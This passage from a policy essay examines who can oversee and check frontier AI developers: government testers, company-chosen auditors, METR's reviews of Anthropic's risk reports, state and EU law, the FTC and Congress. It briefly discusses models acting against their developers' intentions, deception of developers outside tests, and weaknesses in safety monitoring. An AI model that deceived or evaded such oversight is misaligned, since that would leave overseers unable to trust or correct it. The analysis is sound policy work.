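OpenAI's restricted launch soon after the Anthropic dispute suggests that one AI company's trouble can spread to others. But a developer can also gain customers when a rival's model goes offline. Nuclear utilities had less to gain from a competitor's misfortune because, according to King and Lenox, government regulation reduced economic competition between them. The frankness of INPO's reviews is therefore difficult to copy in AI, where an inspector from another company could learn valuable secrets. Inspectors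 who don't work for a competitor would be a better choice.

### Where the comparison with AI is weakest

AI mostly benefits from having fewer companies involved. The chemical association had about 180 members, while six companies signed the White House accord. Members of a small group can more easily notice who isn't doing their share, and each company bears more of the harm if the public loses trust in the industry. However, while INPO covered every US nuclear plant, the accord doesn't cover every large AI developer, and customers can use models from companies that have promised nothing.

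The speed of AI development is a more serious problem. INPO's two-year inspection cycle suited reactors that run for decades, but Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in about half a year. An inspector who visited every two years would miss several generations of models.

The comparison still has some value, because INPO inspected organizations as well as machines. It found weak supervision at Peach Bottom in 1984 and many of the same problems in 1987. An AI developer's habits may also change more slowly than its models. Outsiders could check whether its safety team can delay a launch, or whether managers act on staff warnings. The findings would probably remain useful when the next model came out. Each new model would still need testing, since a well-run company can build something dangerous.

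The biggest weakness is the lack of an agreed measure of harm. Because federal law already required factories to report their toxic releases, researchers could discover that Responsible Care wasn't working. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI models have no comparable public record of harmful incidents and near misses, so an AI program could fail in the same way and no one could show it.

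A poor measure can also mislead. BP reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75% between 1999 and 2009, a period in which an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. Investigators found that managers had measured and rewarded personal safety, such as avoiding falls and sprains, while neglecting the safety of the industrial process. After the explosion, BP appointed an independent expert to follow its reforms, and the expert reported that its US refineries had met nearly all their 2009 milestones on schedule. In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while drilling a BP well.

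The refineries and the rig were separate operations, so the expert wasn't wrong about the milestones. But companies can meet deadlines and improve a familiar statistic while a rarer and much larger danger remains. An AI developer could hire its auditor on time and report that its model refuses more harmful requests each year, even if the risk of a severe failure were growing. A legal duty to report serious incidents and near misses in a common format would give researchers something closer to the chemical data. They would still need to know how widely each model was used, because ten incidents in a million tasks imply a very different risk from ten in a billion.

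## Who can act on a bad finding

The fifth condition for effective oversight is that someone acts when a developer falls short. Suppose in mid-December 2026 testers find that an unreleased model from a large American developer gives novices substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen, and that about one attack in five gets past its safeguards. The developer disputes the testers' method and still plans to launch in three weeks. The model is only average at hacking, so it probably falls outside the testing framework the White House set up under Executive Order 14409.

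Where the finding goes depends on who made it.

| Who finds the danger | Who hears about it | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| The Center | The developer and other agencies | The White House, in practice |
| A Consortium member | Anyone the member chooses to tell | The member, unless it has a contract with the developer that forbids publication |
| An auditor working under the White House accord | A committee of the developer's board | The auditor or the developer, depending on their contract |
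| An employee of the developer | Managers, or state and federal officials | Mostly the developer, since employees usually owe it confidentiality |

None of these people can hold back the launch. The Center is part of the government, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it. The board committee could overrule the company's managers, but then the company would be policing itself.

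### The alarm over Fable 5

The closest real case, the June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5, began with Amazon, a member of the Consortium. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed a finding by one of his researchers to officials, and the Commerce Department's export controls soon took the model offline.

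A bad finding can have severe consequences very quickly. But a chief executive with access to senior officials raised this one, and a researcher at a small charity with the same evidence might have waited much longer to be heard. The Center seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, yet Transformer reported that the Center's evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among cabinet members, White House staff and business leaders.

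The government might try export controls again on the model in the example, but they are poorly suited to the danger because they restrict what reaches foreigners. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it, and Reddie noted that lawyers still disagree about whether the rule covers the use of a model that runs on American servers. The June order shut out everyone only because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality. A developer that could check might keep serving Americans, including one who wanted to make a pathogen.

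The process was also hard to learn from. The Commerce Department acted through an unpublished letter. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warned that a series of such decisions can come to work like a rule that nobody had the chance to comment on. Gold (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, reported that companies weren't sure which agency was in charge, because the order to Anthropic came from the Commerce Department and the request to OpenAI two weeks later came from the White House. Brad Carson, who runs a political group that favors AI safety rules, told Gold that the government should be able to recall dangerous models, but called this approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

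In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is set out in statute, transparent and based on technical facts.

### Who controls the Center

The Center's staff are the obvious people to raise an alarm inside the government, but they need to be able to do so even when the news is unwelcome. Since early 2025 they have lost legal backing, leaders and the freedom to publish their assessments of models.

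Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that, within hours of taking office, President Trump repealed President Biden's 2023 order requiring companies to share safety data on advanced systems with the government. The legal backing was therefore already gone when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the Center its mission in June 2025. That mission includes biosecurity, so the Center could still look for the danger in the example. But Lutnick also told the Center to enhance American innovation, and finding the danger would conflict with that goal because it could keep an American product off the market.

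In April 2026 the White House removed the Center's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. Some officials thought the real reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, though it is also reasonable to object to putting a recent employee of one developer in charge of testing its rivals. Burns's replacement resigned after a few months. By November the Center still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in. A director who could lose the job over a political dispute with one company has good reason to ask what the White House wants before issuing findings on any company.

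In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the Center to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration carried out Executive Order 14409, Hindustan Times reported. The administration finished the testing framework in August, and members of Congress began asking that month why the reports had stopped. The reports had not resumed by November, according to the Associated Press. The Center still publishes guidance, including its November draft on measuring uplift. Outsiders can therefore read how the Center thinks a developer should test for biological danger, but not how any developer's model performed.

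White House officials have also moved closer to running the Center. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* described a plan to transfer three senior staff members, who would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The informal reporting to a White House office, which the Associated Press revealed in November, is part of the same shift.

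Some people told the Associated Press that the transfer could bring the Center more prominence and perhaps more money by putting it nearer to the president. A White House official told The Information, which first reported the plan, that poor coordination with the Commerce Department showed why the Center's leaders should be closer to the people making decisions. The events of June support this argument, because good technical staff in another building had little effect on what happened to Fable 5. They might have had more if they had worked for the people making the decisions.

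But influence over a decision helps oversight only if the evaluators can report findings their superiors don't want. Without that independence, they might produce whatever report suits the administration, though independent testers with no influence might write honest reports that nobody reads. A fixed term for the director and a right to publish at least a summary of each result would protect the staff's judgment, whichever agency housed them. No public account of the new arrangement includes either protection, and the extra money hadn't arrived by November.

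In June, OpenAI called for the Center to get more resources and responsibilities, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, praised the technical ability of the Center's staff. This is evidence that developers don't always prefer a weak tester. But OpenAI also had a practical reason to support the Center. The alternative was a process run by national security officials, who might have been more willing to slow a launch than a familiar technical agency with no power to do so.

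### Auditors that developers choose

An outside auditor might publish the finding if the government won't. Under the White House accord, six companies are due to hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, and each will choose its own.

Anthropic is already paying Accenture, a consultancy, to place evaluators inside the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged, when it announced this arrangement, that pooled or government funding would be better. The company is right, because an auditor that wants its contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. If all six companies paid into one fund and a public body assigned the auditors, an auditor could anger one client without losing its income, although it would still depend on the industry as a whole.

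*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, that people moving between audit firms and AI companies be required to wait before starting the new job, and that standard contract terms make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors" like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the nonprofit that Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to inspect the firms that audit public companies. That body could take away an auditor's accreditation, which gives auditors a reason not to be too lenient.

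An independent auditor also needs enough access. The paper's list covers the inside of the model, how the company trained it and divides its computing power, records of internal decisions, and interviews with staff. The paper sets out four levels of assurance. The first matches the best practice of January 2026, and the second, a near-term goal for leading developers, relies less on what the company tells the auditor. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. So even an excellent audit in December 2026 cannot rule out that the developer hid something important.

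In October, Anthropic gave six staff members from the nonprofit evaluator METR access much like that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, with company laptops and office space. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in a company they assess. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access.

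| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | The evaluator, though Anthropic can redact parts |
| Third (METR) | Roughly what an employee sees | Much the same as the second tier |

Evaluators in the upper two tiers can publicly challenge a redaction. But SecureBio, the nonprofit that reviews Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, is in the first tier, so if the model in the example were Anthropic's, the outside group best placed to recognize the danger would need the company's permission to tell the public. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after its current review.

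These terms are better than the ones the companies first wanted. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing two people, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication as late as October 5. Anthropic said this didn't fairly describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. Both companies reasonably worry about trade secrets, since an evaluator might go on to work for a rival. But the information a company most wants to protect can also be what shows how dangerous a model is.

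### What METR could say

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report give the best view of what voluntary review can achieve. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against its intentions was low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but mostly for a different reason. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

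This result is more useful than a pass or a fail. If the models are safe mainly because of their limits, that reassurance won't last as they improve. The reviewers also read an internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than someone who read only the public version would have guessed.

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, and it deserves credit for doing neither. The veto still makes the public record harder to interpret, because the public never sees the reviews a company blocks. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews, five of them critical, and companies block three of the critical ones. The public sees seven reviews, two of them critical, and concludes that about 29% of reviews are critical when the true figure is 50%. If evaluators could at least announce that a company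 had blocked a review, readers could allow for the missing ones.

For a second review, published on November 5, METR had much more access and Anthropic had the right to redact. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions, including its analysis of what might slow the acceleration. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, in which case publishing the material could increase the danger METR was measuring. But the redactions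 also mean that readers must take METR's word on the most important part of the argument.

Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It attributed this to its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not to what it had observed in current ones, so METR's review may not have been the cause. The choice of document still matters, because US securities law makes a company liable to investors for serious misstatements in such a filing, while a misleading blog post carries much less legal risk.

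In both reviews, METR agreed that the risk was low. Neither shows what Anthropic would do if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic and OpenAI can limit evaluators' access or stop using them.

### State and European law

Developers now face some legal requirements. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarizing their assessment of catastrophic risks. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty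 of up to $1 million for each violation.

The duty to report incidents wouldn't apply to the finding in the example, a bad test result before launch, because California's definition of an incident mostly covers harm that has already happened and models that deceive their developers outside a test. The developer's risk staff could still warn state or federal officials, and the law would protect them from retaliation if they warned of a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

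Otherwise, whether the launch is legal would depend mostly on the developer's own framework. The launch breaks California law if the developer promised there not to release a model that gives novices this much help, but it is probably legal if the developer promised only to "consider" the risk. The developer can also change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so in this example it could weaken the framework on launch day and explain why a month later.

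Companies can also separate what they promise from what the law can enforce. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, criticized Anthropic for writing a "frontier compliance framework" that was weaker than its main safety policy and had no binding provisions on the models it uses internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports Amodei's reply that the company needed the flexibility. He has a point, because a company that risks a fine for every ambitious promise will make fewer of them. That is a drawback of turning voluntary frameworks into legal duties, and a reason for legislators to set some minimum contents themselves.

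New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in 2025, the RAISE Act, which would have banned releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Changes agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, a few days before the launch in the example. Developers will have 72 hours to report safety incidents and will face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

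The European Union has the strongest powers to act on a bad finding. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model itself, and ask a developer to restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. A panel of independent scientists can also send the Commission a formal alert about a dangerous model. A developer that refuses to cooperate risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

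The size of the penalty makes a large difference. Suppose postponing the launch would cost the developer $100 million, and its annual revenue is $30 billion. A $1 million fine wouldn't change the decision even if the developer were certain to pay it. The maximum European fine would be $900 million, so postponing would be cheaper if the chance of paying it were above one in nine. A state could seek fines for several violations at once, and the Commission may seldom impose the maximum, but neither would close so wide a gap. For Americans, the weakness of the European law is that the developer could avoid a dispute with the Commission by launching only in the United States.

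State laws may not last in their present form either. *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) describes an order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't cancel a state law by itself, since that takes a court or Congress.

### Broken promises as deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers, including about AI. It considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that would affect their choices. If the developer's launch announcement told customers that its safeguards reliably block biological misuse, while its managers knew that one attack in five succeeds, the claim could be deceptive. Saying that the company "takes safety seriously" almost certainly wouldn't be, so companies again have an incentive to keep their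 promises vague.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order requiring the company to stop, and can seek large penalties if the company violates it. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. Seven years is a long time in AI, but an order could require regular outside assessments, a compulsory version of the audits that companies now arrange for themselves.

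This power is already in use. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Neither the Center nor a Consortium member can issue a subpoena. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the president's new AI task force, whose job includes keeping the United States ahead in AI, so doubts about political independence apply to the FTC too.

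The task force has no known power over the accord. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reported in October that nothing released by then gave the task force a role in enforcing the companies' promises.

### The bills in Congress

In July, Transformer described two proposals by members of Congress that would give the Center firmer standing. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the Center's existing duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million a year. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorize $100 million and put the Center in charge of licensing auditors. Every frontier developer would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The first bill would make the Center harder to sideline, and the second would ensure that an auditor examined the model in the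 example, but neither, as described, would stop the launch.

The dispute in autumn 2026 was about stopping model launches. Anthropic circulated a draft bill that thezvi described as a variation on the rival Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. After Politico published the draft on October 16, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was not precise enough and promised to rewrite.

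In the earlier example of a trial with 200 novices, the data couldn't show whether the uplift was above the limit. On that evidence, whichever side had the burden of proof, the government or the developer, would lose. Anthropic's draft puts the burden on the government and also requires the danger to be "imminent", which is especially hard to show when the danger depends on a novice spending months in a laboratory.

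Amodei argued in his defense that Anthropic had shown it would make sacrifices for safety. He said the company had its first Mythos-class models in February but waited until June, when it had better safeguards, to make one generally available. That is a fair answer to critics who doubt his motives, but a statute also has to work for companies whose leaders would have released such a model in February.

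### Adding force without losing cooperation

The Federation of American Scientists wants to improve the existing voluntary process. It proposes that federally funded research centers assess models under Executive Order 14409 and that NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access. The arrangement would resemble FedRAMP, in which outside assessors check the security of cloud services before federal agencies decide whether to authorize them. Several of the centers already work for the Defense Department, so the plan should cost less than building a new agency.

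The plan would make the government's judgment more credible but would do less to ensure that a bad finding has consequences. A developer could still decline to take part, and the order's focus on hacking would still leave out the pathogen model. The plan's designers were trying to preserve the order's goals, so these are limits of the order more than flaws in the plan.

Governments could use their buying power to reach more companies without creating a new regulator. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments require audits from their AI suppliers, with stricter requirements for health and defense, and that they settle how insurance should cover AI risks. A developer that wanted federal contracts would then have to accept an audit, but could still refuse if it didn't need the contracts.

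Speed is a more serious objection to all these plans. The paper itself warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. David Sacks, a White House adviser and investor, warned in June that overzealous testing could slow deployment and hinder innovation, whoever ran it. A long review of every update would be hard to justify. A full review of major new models, with a shorter check when a later change raised a specific concern, would be easier to defend.

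The objection about state power deserves equal weight. During the GPT-5.6 review, OpenAI's Sam Altman said he accepted extensive safety testing but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*. An official who can block a launch can also favor a friendly company or punish a critic, and the administration's feud with Anthropic makes this a real concern. But the absence of a law granting that power didn't protect Anthropic in June. A law could allow a short hold on a release, perhaps 30 days, when testers report a danger above a published limit, and require the government to persuade a court before extending it. A mistaken finding would then delay the developer by a month at most, and officials would have to give their reasons.

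A duty to tell the government about problems would be easier to pass because it wouldn't delay anything. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the task force's charter proposes examining whether AI companies should have to report security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. The task force's report is due within 120 days. Unless the duty also covered dangerous test results, the developer in the example could launch its model without telling the government anything.
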